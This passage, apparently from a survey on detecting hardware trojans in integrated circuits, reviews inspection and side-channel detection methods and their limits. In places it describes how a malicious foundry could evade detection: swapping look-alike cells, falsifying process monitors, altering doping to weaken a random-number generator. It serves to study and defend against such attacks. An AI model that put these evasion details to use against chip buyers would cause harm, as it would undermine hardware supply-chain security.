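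They applied the idea to a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces 128-bit numbers for use as secret keys. The trojan fixes most of the generator's internal bits at values the attacker knows, so each number depends on only n unpredictable bits, where the attacker chooses n. If n is 32, the attacker has to try about 4 billion possibilities instead of 3.4 × 10^38. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and the standard statistical tests for randomness.

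Becker and colleagues argued that ordinary photographs of a chip's layers do not reveal the type of doping, especially in small technologies. They conceded that a dedicated set-up might, but thought it impractical for a chip with millions of transistors. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that a standard electron microscope can reveal the doping type. They used passive voltage contrast, a technique already used to find faults. The beam leaves electric charge on the exposed contacts, and the doping underneath affects how easily the charge drains away, so contacts above different types of doping differ in brightness.

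So an inspector can find a doping trojan, but has to look for it specifically. Sugawara and colleagues used a purpose-made test chip. On a whole commercial chip, the inspector would have to expose the contacts so evenly that a difference in brightness could only come from the doping. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, expect this to be costly and difficult. Even then, the inspector would see the type of doping more readily than its concentration. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier trojan that changed the concentration to make a chip wear out sooner. A layout file contains shapes and doesn't specify the concentration.

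### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues focused mainly on a simpler attack, in which someone replaces a standard cell with another from the same library. They wanted to know why Puschner and colleagues had missed three such replacements at 28 nanometres. A better microscope would help if the images were too poor, but it might not if the cells themselves looked alike.

To separate the two explanations, they reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, which show up as bright dots. They lined up 50 images of each cell type and kept the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the dust and noise. Then they compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, and measured similarity as the share of their vias that coincided. If two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 of these line up, the similarity is 0.75.

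All four libraries contained pairs of cells with different functions that were practically indistinguishable in the pictures. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. The 28-nanometre library was the worst, with five pairs that scored 1 and an average similarity of 0.5, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the other three. Dorschel and colleagues expect still smaller processes to be worse. That is plausible because smaller cells tend to have more regular layouts, but the evidence comes from only one library of each size.

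They also repeated Puschner and colleagues' test with a different rule. Their program flags a cell that fits another type better than its own, whereas the original test flagged any cell that fit its own type badly. A smudge makes a cell fit every type worse, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm under the new rule. The program found all 24 swapped gates, including the three missed before. It wrongly flagged 30 cells at 90 nanometres, 16 at 40 and 91 at 28, but more than 5,000 at 65, where it mistook bright specks for vias.

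A better analysis of the same pictures was therefore enough to find the three missing changes. But the random swaps had made the problem look easier than it is, because none of them involved a perfect match. An attacker who picks cells with identical via patterns can defeat both programs, and sharper pictures of the same kind would not help. To show that such a swap can do harm, Dorschel and colleagues prepared layouts of an open-source processor but did not manufacture it. Replacing a handful of cells gave every program unrestricted privileges.

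While the chip is still being designed, the designer can set the design software to exclude the nine cell types involved in the five matching pairs. Doing so made the 28-nanometre processor only 0.013% larger and raised its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but the design would no longer contain anything that looked like it. A buyer whose chip already uses those cells has to rely on voltage contrast or other tests.

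### How small a chip can an inspector check?

Most published research concerns older chips. Of the papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, 40 studied the inspection of modern chips and named the manufacturing process. Most of those covered processes between 180 and 28 nanometres, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered processes at 22 nanometres or below, where the transistors have raised fins instead of lying flat. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes, and note that researchers have not yet achieved error-free results even on older chips.

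Specialised laboratories have gone further in taking chips apart. Kovac (2023), in a talk from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, presented results down to 7 nanometres. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the layers of a 10-nanometre chip with a beam of argon ions. The beam normally wears away metal and insulation at different speeds, so the operators add water vapour to even them out. They identify each layer by the ultraviolet light it gives off. A microscope with many electron beams then photographs large areas quickly, which addresses part of the time problem.

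Their pictures clearly show individual wires and vias, but some areas kept remnants of the layer above, and uneven brightness along the wires made it hard for conventional software to trace them. Voltage contrast also showed some of the doping, but only in the wells, the larger regions in which transistors sit, and not in the small areas that Becker and colleagues altered. The article describes taking the chip apart and photographing it, but reports no test of whether an inspector could find a trojan that way.

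The newest processes add another obstacle. Intel's 18A, for example, supplies power through metal wiring behind the transistors, so an inspector working from the back of the chip can no longer reach the cells just by removing silicon.

### What the layout file leaves out

Even with perfect pictures, the inspector would have to work out what to compare them with, because the designer's file does not completely describe a clean chip.

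Foundries and their partners often supply standard cells and memories as outlines that show only the size and the connection points. The designer arranges these outlines, and the foundry fills in the contents before making the masks, so the designer's file lacks the contents that the inspector wants to check. Puschner and colleagues' method can still work with such a file. In the published dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the layout files contain only cell outlines and anonymised labels. But the method relies on comparing many copies of the same cell. A memory contains many identical storage cells, so an odd one would stand out, but the control circuits around them may appear only once, leaving no copies to compare.

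The foundry may also add shapes of its own. Metal has to cover each layer fairly evenly for the layer to polish flat, so either the designer or the foundry fills empty areas with small pieces of unconnected metal. If the foundry does this, even a clean chip contains many shapes that the designer's file lacks. The inspector has to check that each of these pieces is unconnected, because an attacker could hide a real wire among them.

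A third difference comes from printing. The smallest shapes on a chip are finer than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so they blur. Foundries compensate by distorting the shapes on the mask, so even an untampered mask does not match the layout file. The printed chip should closely match the layout, but with rounded corners and slightly different widths. The inspector has to tolerate these differences, and can therefore miss a small enough malicious change. Vashistha and colleagues mention trojans of this kind, such as a wire thinned so that it fails early.

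The foundry could provide its final version of the file, with the cells filled in and its own shapes added. This would give the inspector a more complete drawing, but the foundry, which is the suspect, would have edited it. The designer can check that the file contains everything in the original and that the added metal connects to nothing. To check the contents of the cells and memories, the designer would still need a description from someone other than the foundry, or would have to work out what each cell does from the drawn transistors.

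Comparing a chip with its layout file assumes that the original design is clean. Puschner and colleagues state this assumption openly, and Dorschel and colleagues share it. A trojan that is already in the layout file passes the comparison because the chip and the file match.

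## Can a calibrated simulation replace a golden chip?

The designer's files can also provide a reference. A simulator can use them to calculate how much current a clean chip should draw and how long its signals should take, and the tester can compare these figures with measurements of the real chip. This doesn't destroy the chip or require photographs, which are hardest to get for the newest processes. But the simulator also needs a model of the foundry's transistors and wires, and real wafers never fit the model exactly.

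### How far real chips drift from the model

*LASCA*, which applies this idea to delays, explains how the gap arises. A foundry releases its transistor model soon after a new process is ready for production, with a safety margin so that most chips will work. It then keeps improving the process to raise yield and cut costs, so its chips increasingly differ from the released model. Designers add their own margin by assuming a worst-case supply voltage, which most signals never encounter.

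This drift can hide a trojan. *LASCA* uses a cell library in which a simple two-input gate takes 45 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Suppose the model predicts a delay of 700 picoseconds for a path, but the real process is 5% faster, which cuts the delay by 35 picoseconds. If an attacker adds such a gate to the path, the path will be only 10 picoseconds slower than predicted.

Measurements of electrical current have the same problem. In the earlier example, clean chips averaged 100 mA with a standard deviation of 2 mA, and the tester set the threshold at 103.29 mA. If the 100 mA is a prediction and clean chips from the real wafers average 103 mA, the test flags 44% of them. If they average 97 mA, the test catches the 6.6 mA trojan only 56% of the time instead of 95%.

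The tester could correct the prediction by measuring many of the suspect chips and using their average, but that average would include the effect of any trojan they all share. It would be better to measure something on the same wafer that shows how the manufacturing process turned out and is unlikely to contain the trojan.

### Correcting the simulation with process control monitors

Foundries already put such structures on their wafers. A process control monitor is a simple circuit, such as a single transistor or a short chain of gates, whose readings show how manufacturing went. Some monitors are on the chips themselves, and others are in the kerf, the strips between chips that a saw later cuts away. Liu, Huang and Makris (2014), in *Hardware trojan detection through golden chip-free statistical side-channel fingerprinting*, used monitors to correct a simulation:

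1. A simulator generates many virtual clean chips, varying the transistors at random as the foundry's model says they vary. For each virtual chip it calculates the monitor readings, p, and the fingerprint, x.
2. A regression program learns a function g that predicts the fingerprint from the monitor readings.
3. The tester reads the monitors on the real wafers.
4. A second program reweights the virtual chips so that their monitor readings are distributed like the real ones.
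5. The function g predicts the clean fingerprints that go with these corrected readings, and a statistical model adds rare but legitimate cases.
6. A third program draws a boundary around the predicted fingerprints, and the tester flags any real chip that falls outside it.

The regression chooses g to make the total squared error, Σ |xᵢ − g(pᵢ)|², as small as it can over the virtual chips. Suppose there is one monitor, a chain of gates with a predicted delay of 10 nanoseconds, and the fingerprint is a single current reading. Faster transistors usually draw more current, so the program might find that

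g(p) = 100 + 20 × (10 − p)

with p in nanoseconds and the result in milliamperes. If the real monitors average 9.85 nanoseconds, clean chips should average 103 mA. The tester now has the right C without having measured the suspect circuit.

Reweighting corrects the whole distribution. If readings near 9.85 nanoseconds make up 5% of the simulated population but 15% of the real one, each virtual chip with such a reading should count three times. Kernel mean matching, a standard way to find the weights, chooses them to minimise

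‖ (1/n) Σ wᵢ φ(pᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(rⱼ) ‖²

Here pᵢ are the readings of the n virtual chips, wᵢ are their weights, and rⱼ are the m real readings. The function φ turns each reading into a long list of features, so that the two populations match in shape as well as on average. Reweighting only works if the virtual readings cover the range of the real ones. If every real monitor is faster than every virtual one, no choice of weights can make the populations match.

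For the boundary, a one-class support vector machine, which Bao and colleagues used on pictures, can learn from the predicted fingerprints. It gives a new fingerprint x the score

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ

where k is close to 1 if x lies near the predicted fingerprint xᵢ and close to 0 if it is far away. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the cut-off ρ, and the tester flags a chip with a negative score. Because few virtual chips have extreme values, a boundary fitted to them alone would exclude some unusual clean chips. Step 5 prevents this by estimating what the edges of the population look like and drawing many more examples from the estimate.

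Calibration improves C more than it reduces V. A single boundary for the whole population must still allow for the full spread of clean chips, which is 2 mA in the example. A tester could instead use each chip's own monitor to set its threshold. If clean chips with the same monitor reading had a spread of only 0.5 mA, a trojan would have to draw about 1.6 mA to be caught 95% of the time, rather than 6.6 mA. The 0.1 mA trojan would still escape more than 90% of the time.

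### The wireless chips

Liu and colleagues tested the method on manufactured chips with known trojans. The chips encrypt data with AES, a standard encryption algorithm, and send it by radio. *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, an earlier paper by Liu, Jin and Makris (2013), describes measurements of 40 copies each of three versions, one clean and two with trojans. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made these chips in a 350-nanometre process.

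In *Security and Trust in the Analog/Mixed-Signal/RF Domain*, Antonopoulos, Kapatsori and Makris explain how the trojans work. Both read the 128-bit secret key from its register and leak one key bit with each encrypted bit the chip transmits. The first uses only one extra transistor in the transmitter's power amplifier to make the signal slightly stronger when the key bit is 0. The second raises the signal's frequency instead. An attacker with an antenna and an oscilloscope can read the key, but an ordinary receiver does not detect the change.

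Even at the strongest of 15 settings, every infected chip's transmission power stayed within three standard deviations of the clean average. To tell the versions apart, the researchers had each chip transmit the same six blocks of encrypted data and applied principal component analysis to the power readings. With a one-class boundary, this clearly separated the three groups. According to the project's report on Grantome, a database of research grants, the method works because the attacker has to encode the key systematically to be able to read it, which leaves a statistical pattern. The first trojan adds power only for some bits, whereas a clean chip with a strong transmitter sends everything at higher power.

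The 2013 test learned the boundary from chips known to be clean. In 2014 Liu and colleagues replaced them with the calibrated simulation and found the resulting boundary almost as effective. This is good evidence that a simulation can be corrected well enough to find a real trojan in real silicon. But 40 clean chips are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if a test flagged none of them, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 7%. The manufacturing process was also old, and the trojans changed a radio signal that the tester could measure directly. A trojan in a large digital chip would contribute a much smaller share of what the tester measures.

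The experiment also used honest monitors. The researchers had designed the trojans themselves, and the foundry had no reason to falsify the readings.

### Using every path as a monitor

*LASCA* raises a different objection, that monitors are too few and too simple to show how each type of gate and each metal layer turned out. They show only roughly whether a chip is fast or slow. The researchers therefore used the chip's ordinary signal paths as monitors.

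Design software predicts each path's delay by adding up the delays of its gates and wires, a calculation called static timing analysis. The researchers first improve this prediction by estimating the supply voltage along each path instead of assuming the worst case everywhere. The tester then measures the real delays by raising the clock frequency in small steps until a signal arrives too late. A small neural network learns to predict the difference between the calculated and measured delays from 48 properties of the path, including the number and strength of its gates and the length of its wires in each metal layer. The tester adds this correction to the calculated delay and flags the path if the result still differs from the measured delay by more than four standard deviations of the network's usual error.

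To reduce process variation, the tester first sorts the chips into fast, normal and slow groups, trains a network for each, and averages each path's delay over all the chips in a group. (The paper says that averaging over N chips makes random variation N times smaller. The correct factor is √N, so 100 chips reduce it tenfold.)

The network learns from suspect chips, so its training data may contain the trojan. The risk is limited because drift affects every path, while a trojan affects only a few. When the researchers included 20 or 40 infected paths among the thousands used for training, the results hardly changed. In the terms used earlier, *LASCA* gets part of C from the design and the rest from the assumption that T is absent from most of the chip. A foundry could exploit that assumption with a change that affects many paths in a regular way, which the network would learn to treat as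 drift.

The researchers had no manufactured chips, so they simulated three circuits in a 32-nanometre process. To imitate drift, they made all transistors 5% faster or slower and changed the electrical load of the wires to match. They then added payload gates to some paths and trigger connections to others.

| | AES encryption | Ethernet | S38417, a standard test circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 114,000 | 40,000 | 6,000 |
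| Network's typical error, fast group | 7.5 ps | 9.7 ps | 6.9 ps |
| Threshold, fast group | 29.9 ps | 38.7 ps | 27.5 ps |
| Payloads detected, fast group | 86.1% | 88.6% | 80.3% |
| Payloads detected, normal group | 87.8% | 85.5% | 82.2% |
| Payloads detected, slow group | 88.6% | 87.3% | 83.7% |
| Payloads detected without sorting by speed | 78% | 80% | 77% |

The paper gives the detection rate as close to 90%, but the average over the three circuits and three groups is about 86%. Triggers were detected less often than payloads because a trigger only adds load to a wire, while a payload adds a whole gate's delay. A real trojan has both, often with several trigger connections, so the tester has more than one chance to detect it. A simpler correction, which shifted every predicted delay by the same amount, did clearly worse than the network.

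It is unclear whether the false alarm figures, which range from 0.11 to 0.48, are percentages or fractions. Their heading calls them percentages, but the same table gives some detection rates as fractions. Out of 100,000 clean paths, the test would wrongly flag between 110 and 480 if the figures are percentages, and between 11,000 and 48,000 if they are fractions. Even at the lower rates, someone would have to investigate some flagged paths in a large clean design.

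The simulated drift was also easy to correct. The network's error was about the same with a 5% shift as with none, so most of the error did not come from drift. A real process could drift differently for each gate type and metal layer. *Golden-Chip Free Side Channel Delay Analysis Test for Hardware Trojan* (2021), a dissertation that develops the method further, again reports detection close to 90% in simulation.

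*LASCA* averages over many chips, so it tests the batch rather than any one chip. It assumes that every chip carries the trojan. If only 1% do, a 45-picosecond delay shrinks to 0.45 picoseconds in the average, far below any of the thresholds. The method therefore suits trojans added by altering the masks. Destroying a single chip is also enough in that case if an inspector can see the change, so the method would be most useful for chips too small to photograph reliably.

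An attacker can also target wires that the delay tests don't cover. The tester cannot raise the clock high enough to measure very short paths, so *LASCA* leaves these to power tests. It drops a wire altogether if the software finds no input pattern that tests a path through it. The foundry has the layout file, so it could run similar software to find the dropped wires.

### Predicting a spectrum from the design code

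Electromagnetic emissions offer another way to use the design as a reference. *Hardware trojan detection through chip-free electromagnetic side-channel statistical analysis* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) and a 2021 follow-up predict a clean chip's emission spectrum from trusted design code and compare it with the suspect chip's.

A spectrum shows how strong the emissions are at each frequency, and some of its features depend very little on the manufacturing process. Suppose a chip with a 48 MHz clock encrypts the same block repeatedly, taking 12 clock cycles each time. Its activity repeats 4 million times a second, so the spectrum has peaks at multiples of 4 MHz. If a trojan contains a counter that advances on every cycle, one of its bits repeats every 16 cycles and can add peaks at 3, 6 and 9 MHz, where the clean design has none. An external clock sets these frequencies, so manufacturing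 differences that make a chip's transistors faster or slower don't move the peaks.

Peak heights are harder to predict because they depend on the transistors, the layout and the position of the probe, none of which are specified by the design code alone. A trojan that switches in step with the encryption changes only the heights and adds no new frequencies. To find it, the tester again needs the foundry's model or some way to calibrate the prediction.

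Recent work has moved away from predicting what a clean chip should emit. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) justifies this by noting that manufactured chips may differ from what their designers assumed. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) considers it impractical to rely on design data or precise timing models. Its method runs varied workloads on the suspect chip and rescales every recording to the same average and spread, which removes the absolute levels that are hardest to predict by simulation. Detection then depends on the trojan becoming active during some of the recordings, perhaps only 2% to 5% of them.

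### Could a foundry make the monitors misreport?

A calibrated simulation removes the need for a golden chip, but the tester still has to trust the design, the foundry's model and the readings used for calibration. Like the layout file, the simulation cannot reveal a trojan that is already in the design.

Monitors are the easiest of the three to falsify. Sawing the wafer into chips destroys the monitors in the kerf, so a buyer who receives finished chips must rely on the foundry's report of their readings. The foundry could also alter the monitors slightly, for example by shortening their transistors' channels. In the example above, a monitor that ran 0.05% too fast would raise the predicted clean current by 0.1 mA, enough to hide the small trojan. It would have to run 3.3% too fast to hide the 6.6 mA trojan, which is still a modest change.

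A falsified monitor is less useful to an attacker when the fingerprint has many readings. In the earlier example, the tester measured a chip's current at moments A and B. A monitor that runs too fast makes the tester expect more current at both moments, because a faster process would raise both readings. If the trojan draws its 0.1 mA only at B, the difference between the two readings still doesn't match the expected difference, so the tester can catch it. Falsified monitors therefore help mainly with trojans that look like process variation, which are already the hardest to detect.

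A false process model could do more damage. The program learns g entirely from simulated chips, so if the model wrongly predicts extra current at B, the tester will expect it there, and even monitors that haven't been tampered with won't correct the mistake. But this attack takes more planning, because a foundry often supplies the model before it has seen the design it wants to attack. It also normally gives the same model to many customers, who would notice if their own chips behaved differently. A buyer who receives a special version of the model loses this protection. A foundry could also exaggerate how much its transistors vary, which would widen the clean region so that small trojans of any kind could fall inside it.

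### What independent structures would help?

The designer can put monitors on the chip itself, and the buyer can read them after delivery, so the foundry never handles the readings. Zhang and Tehranipoor propose a network of ring oscillators spread across the whole chip, partly to compensate for process variation. A foundry trying to falsify many such structures, built from different kinds of gates, would have to keep them consistent with one another and with the rest of the chip.

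An inspector can also photograph the monitors to check whether they match the layout file. At the speed that Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28-nanometre chip, photographing the cells of a monitor 100 micrometres square (0.01 square millimetres) would take about 22 minutes, compared with months for a large chip. The pictures would not show a small change in doping concentration, and they would cover only the samples that the inspector destroyed.

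Ordinary signal paths are harder to falsify than dedicated monitors because the chip needs them to function. A foundry could still hide a trojan's delay by making other gates on the same path faster. Those gates usually belong to other paths as well, which would then be faster than expected. *LASCA* checks for deviations in only one direction, so a tester concerned about this form of concealment should check both directions.

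The tester still needs the foundry's model to work out what the readings from these structures imply for a clean chip. A buyer could build a separate model by ordering test chips through another customer and measuring their transistors. To corrupt that model, the foundry would have to falsify chips without knowing what they were for. However, the buyer would have to pay for another production run and repeat the measurements as the process drifted.

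## Can a chip be compared with itself?

In self-referencing, the tester uses one region of a chip, or one moment of its operation, as the standard for another. Both belong to the same piece of silicon, so manufacturing has affected them in much the same way. The tester therefore has less to predict about how a clean chip should behave, and that prediction is the only reason to model the manufacturing process.

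### Comparing one region with another

Suppose a tester can activate two regions of a chip separately. The regions are designed to draw currents a₁ and a₂, and process variation multiplies all currents on the chip by a factor p. The tester then measures p·a₁ and p·a₂, and their ratio is a₁/a₂ for any value of p.

If both regions should draw 10 mA and p is 1.08, each draws 10.8 mA and the ratio of their currents is 1. A trojan that adds 0.2 mA to the first region raises its current to 11.0 mA and the ratio to 1.019.

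If p has a standard deviation of 8% between chips, a rise of 1.9% in one region's current is only 0.23 standard deviations. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would catch the trojan about 8% of the time. Taking the ratio cancels p, but each region also varies on its own. If this local variation is 1% per region, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 1.4%, and the trojan shifts it by 1.3 standard deviations. Because the tester doesn't know which region to suspect, the test must flag both low and high ratios, and it catches only about 26% of infected chips at the same false alarm rate.

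Du, Narasimhan and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Referencing*, applied this idea to every pair of regions on a chip. For regions i and j, with currents Iᵢ and Iⱼ, they calculate

Sᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ − Iⱼ) / Iᵢ

To show that process variation cancels, they start with a single gate, whose switching current is roughly k(V − Vₜ)². Here V is the supply voltage, Vₜ is the threshold voltage, and k depends on the process and the type of gate. The threshold voltage deviates from its intended value by a shift common to the whole chip, a shift common to the region and a random shift for each gate. The random shifts largely average out. If each gate's current varies independently by 7%, the total for 50 gates varies by only 1%. If the regional shifts are also negligible, what remains is

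Sᵢⱼ = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / nᵢ

where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of gates that switch. With 1,000 gates switching in one region and 800 in the other, the value is 0.2 on fast and slow chips alike.

This formula assumes the same k everywhere, but an adder and a multiplier contain different mixtures of gates, so a designer can't rely on gate counts from the netlist to work out the expected values. Du and colleagues therefore take these values, and the threshold for flagging a chip, from clean chips or extensive simulations. Their method removes much of V, the process variation, but the tester still needs to know C, now as a ratio. In the example above, a 1.9% error in the expected ratio would be as large as the trojan's effect.

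They simulated a 70-nanometre process with a trojan that took up less than 0.01% of the circuit. In an arithmetic unit, the method detected 94.1% of infected chips with a false alarm rate of 0.9%. In a digital filter, the figures were 93.4% and 2.3%. (They simulated 500 clean and 500 infected arithmetic units, and neither 94.1% nor 0.9% of 500 is a whole number, so the rates may come from fitted curves and not from a count.)

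They also tested ten field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. All ten ran a simple processor, and two also contained a trojan, a 16-bit shift register that took up 0.08% of the area. The method identified both infected chips and traced the trojan to the subtracter. But the researchers set the limits using the eight clean chips, and the two clean chips in the final test were among those eight, so the test gives no evidence about false alarms.

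If a chip has identical regions, such as several copies of one processor core, the tester doesn't need a clean chip or a simulation to find the expected ratio of their currents, because the design fixes it at 1. But the tester has to assume that the attacker didn't alter every copy in the same way. That is risky if the attacker is the foundry, which can paste the same change into each core when it edits the layout file. More generally, a trojan that raises every region's current by the same percentage leaves all the ratios unchanged. The comparison also misses a trojan that draws no noticeable current during the tests.

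### Comparing signal paths

Delays allow a more local comparison, since a trojan on one path doesn't have to stand out against the current of a whole region. Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava (2022), in *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection*, compare pairs of paths that pass through the same types of gates:

1. A program simulates the netlist with a million random inputs and picks out the wires that switch less than once in a thousand inputs, since an attacker is likely to use these.
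2. For each such wire, it chooses a suspect path through the wire and a reference path elsewhere with the same number of gates of each type. It prefers pairs whose gates lie close together on the chip. If no suitable reference path exists, the designer adds a few gates to create one.
3. Simulations show how the two delays change together as the process becomes faster or slower. Plotted against each other, they follow a straight line.
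4. The tester measures both delays on the real chip and flags it if they lie too far from the line.

For example, suppose the suspect path should take 400 picoseconds and the reference path 500. On a chip that is 10% slower, they take 440 and 550, which is still on the line. If the tester measures 440 and 500, the process can't easily explain the result, but a trojan that adds 40 picoseconds to the suspect path can. The distance from the line, relative to the size of the expected delays, is

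d = |αPₛ − Pᵣ + β| / (√(1 + α²) · √(Pₛ₀² + Pᵣ₀²))

Here Pₛ and Pᵣ are the measured delays of the suspect and reference paths, Pₛ₀ and Pᵣ₀ are their expected values, and α and β describe the line. In this example α is 1.25, β is 0 and d is about 0.049.

Vaikuntapu and colleagues simulated nine standard test circuits of 84 to 659 gates in a 32-nanometre process, with trojans that added as little as one gate to a path. Even for the worst pair of paths in each circuit, the detection rate was 100% in eight circuits and 99% in the ninth. The false alarm rate was zero in six circuits and 3% in three. Those rates are for one pair, whereas the tester flags a chip if any pair looks abnormal. One of the circuits with a 3% rate had 13 pairs. If all 13 had that rate and their false alarms were independent, the test would reject 33% of clean chips.

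The chosen paths covered between 4% and 56% of each circuit's wires, so a trojan attached to a busier wire could lie outside all of them. The method also misses a trojan that adds the same delay to both paths of a pair. The researchers estimated an attacker's chance of guessing the right pair at between one in 8 million and one in 190,000, but this assumes random guessing. As with *LASCA*, the foundry has the layout file and could run similar software. A designer could make the choice less predictable by picking at random among the suitable pairs.

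The method needs no golden chip, but it relies on a clean netlist and on the foundry's model of process variation, which determines the line and the threshold. The model can be less accurate than a full simulation would require, because an error that affects both paths proportionally has little effect on the comparison.

### Building the reference into the chip

If the design doesn't contain good reference paths, the designer can add dedicated ones. Li and colleagues propose sensors that copy short sequences of gates that occur often in the design. A program groups the sequences whose delays respond similarly to process variation, and places a sensor for each group near the originals. After manufacture, the tester measures the sensors' delays, uses them to predict a path's delay, and compares the prediction with the path's measured delay. Both are ranges, because measurements contain errors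 and the sensors rarely cover a whole path. The tester reports a trojan only if the ranges don't overlap.

In simulations of ten circuits, the trojans added 3% to 10% to each circuit's total delay. The sensors took up 10% to 15% as much space as the logic. The detection rate ranged from 50% to 85%, averaging 71%. Prediction from the design model alone averaged about 65%, so the sensors helped only modestly. One reason may be the assumed measurement error of ±5%, which is as large as many of the trojans' delays.

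A foundry could tamper with a sensor, but slowing it would make the predicted delay too long, so the predicted range would no longer match the range of a clean path. When the researchers put the trojan only in a sensor, they detected it in 58% to 97% of cases. A trojan that slows both the path and its sensor is much harder to detect, because the two ranges shift together.

### Comparing one moment with another

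Comparing a chip's behavior at two moments removes the local differences that remain when comparing two places on it, because the same transistors do the work both times. In *TeSR* (temporal self-referencing), Narasimhan, Wang and colleagues (2011) proposed making a chip repeat exactly the same operations and looking for differences in the current it draws.

The state of a chip is the content of its flip-flops, the cells that each store one bit. A clean chip that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs will switch the same gates in the same order. The tester brings the chip to a chosen state, applies a fixed series of inputs and records the current in each clock cycle. The tester then uses other inputs to return the chip to the starting state and repeats the measurement. A trojan with its own counter will probably hold a different count by then, so its gates will switch differently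 the second time.

In the notation used earlier, each reading is C + V + N + T. C and V are the same both times, so the difference between two readings is

M₁ − M₂ = (N₁ − N₂) + (T₁ − T₂)

The tester needs no estimate of C, and process variation disappears, leaving only noise. The comparison works even if the foundry put the same trojan in every chip. With the earlier ammeter's random error of 1 mA, averaging 10,000 readings of each current leaves an error of about 0.014 mA in the difference, so a trojan that draws 0.05 mA more the first time than the second produces a difference of 3.5 standard deviations. The tester has to restart the chip before each repetition so that the trojan also starts afresh. Otherwise its changes would average out along with the noise.

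Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise*, developed the method further. They simulated three circuits of about 20,000 gates each in a 70-nanometre process, using noise they had measured on real equipment. The table gives the difference between the two recordings in microamperes.

| Circuit | Clean | Counter | Trojan that steps through states on rare events | Key-leaking shift register |
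|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit | 2.7 | 47.3 | 214.3 | 89.9 |
| AES encryption | 3.1 | 87.1 | 215.3 | 78.3 |
| Processor | 3.0 | 4.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |

Most of the trojans stand out clearly, but the value for the counter in the processor is only about a third higher than the clean value. In a separate test on the arithmetic unit, the researchers varied the size of the counter. A method that corrected for process variation by estimating each chip's speed could find only counters with more than 14 flip-flops, while temporal self-referencing found those with more than two. These simulations contradict Li and colleagues, who had described the original version as suitable only for large trojans of this type.

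In a small physical test, Hoque and colleagues measured the current of a processor on three FPGAs, one of which also contained an 8-bit counter as a trojan. The recordings differed by microamperes on the clean chips and by milliamperes on the infected one.

### Trojans that repeat with the chip

If a trojan draws the same current both times, T₁ − T₂ is zero. A trojan that leaks a constant 0.1 mA does this, although comparing regions of the chip might still reveal it. So does a combinational trojan, which has no memory and therefore responds identically to identical inputs. Hoque and colleagues leave small combinational trojans to functional testing, in which a tester tries to activate the payload and checks the outputs.

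The comparison can miss a counter by chance. A 4-bit counter that advances on every clock cycle returns to the same value after 16 cycles, so it goes undetected if the two recordings start 16 cycles apart. Hoque and colleagues recommend reaching the starting state by routes of different lengths, ideally lengths with no common factor. Having no common factor isn't enough, because lengths of 3 and 19 meet that condition but differ by 16, so the counter would have the same value after either route. The tester should vary the differences between the lengths.

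A trojan triggered by an exact sequence of inputs is harder to catch if any wrong input returns it to its first state. It spends nearly all its time in that state, so it is almost always in the same state when both recordings begin. Hoque and colleagues propose adding a test mode that freezes the chip's own flip-flops while the tester applies each input for three consecutive cycles. The clean logic settles during the first cycle and shouldn't switch again, so any switching in the second or third must come from flip-flops the designer didn't add. This works only if an input moves the trojan out of its first state, and the designer has to build in the test mode before manufacture. A foundry that recognised the test mode could also disable the trojan while the chip is in it, so the researchers hide the mode behind a secret sequence of inputs.

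An attacker could also make the trojan follow the chip's state, so that returning the chip to its starting point returns the trojan too. Hoque and colleagues offer a proof that such a trojan needs at least as many states or transitions as the circuit it imitates, which would make it conspicuous. But a flip-flop connected to the same input as one of the chip's own always holds the same bit, so it repeats whenever the chip does, despite having only two states. They also argue that an attacker is unlikely to know which detection method the buyer will use, but the attacker would know if the two sides had agreed on the test in advance.

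A clean chip can also fail this test if the tester forgets to reset a timer or the chip contains a random-number generator, because its current will then differ between recordings. The tester therefore needs a trusted design to know what to restore. The method also assumes that the trojan's activity changes between recordings while the chip's own activity stays the same.

### Watching for the trojan to switch on

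A chip can also carry sensors that monitor it during use. In *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization*, Wang, Panoff and colleagues put a grid of wires in the top two metal layers of a 65-nanometre encryption chip. Switches join the wires into coils of different shapes and positions, which pick up magnetic fields from the circuits below. They divided the chip into 16 overlapping areas and compared each area's spectrum with and without an active trojan.

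The manufactured chip contained four trojans, which accounted for between 1.1% and 7.6% of its standard cells. When any of them became active, a coil above it picked up extra peaks at 48 and 84 MHz. A coil in a part of the chip without trojans showed hardly any change, so the array could also locate the trojan. Detection took fewer than ten recordings and less than 10 milliseconds.

These results come from real silicon, unlike most of the evidence for self-referencing, but the trojans were fairly large. The method compares a chip with itself before its trojan switched on, so it has no baseline if the trojan is always on. Two of the four trojans would normally have run all the time, and the researchers added external switches to record the chip without them. The method also detects a trojan only after it has begun to act, which is too late if it can disable the chip or leak the key in a few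 milliseconds.

The foundry also makes the array. Wang and colleagues point out that an inspector can easily examine the top metal layers, or a trusted foundry could add them. But the switches that shape the coils are transistors at the bottom of the chip, so the inspector would have to examine those too.

### Sorting a chip's emissions into groups

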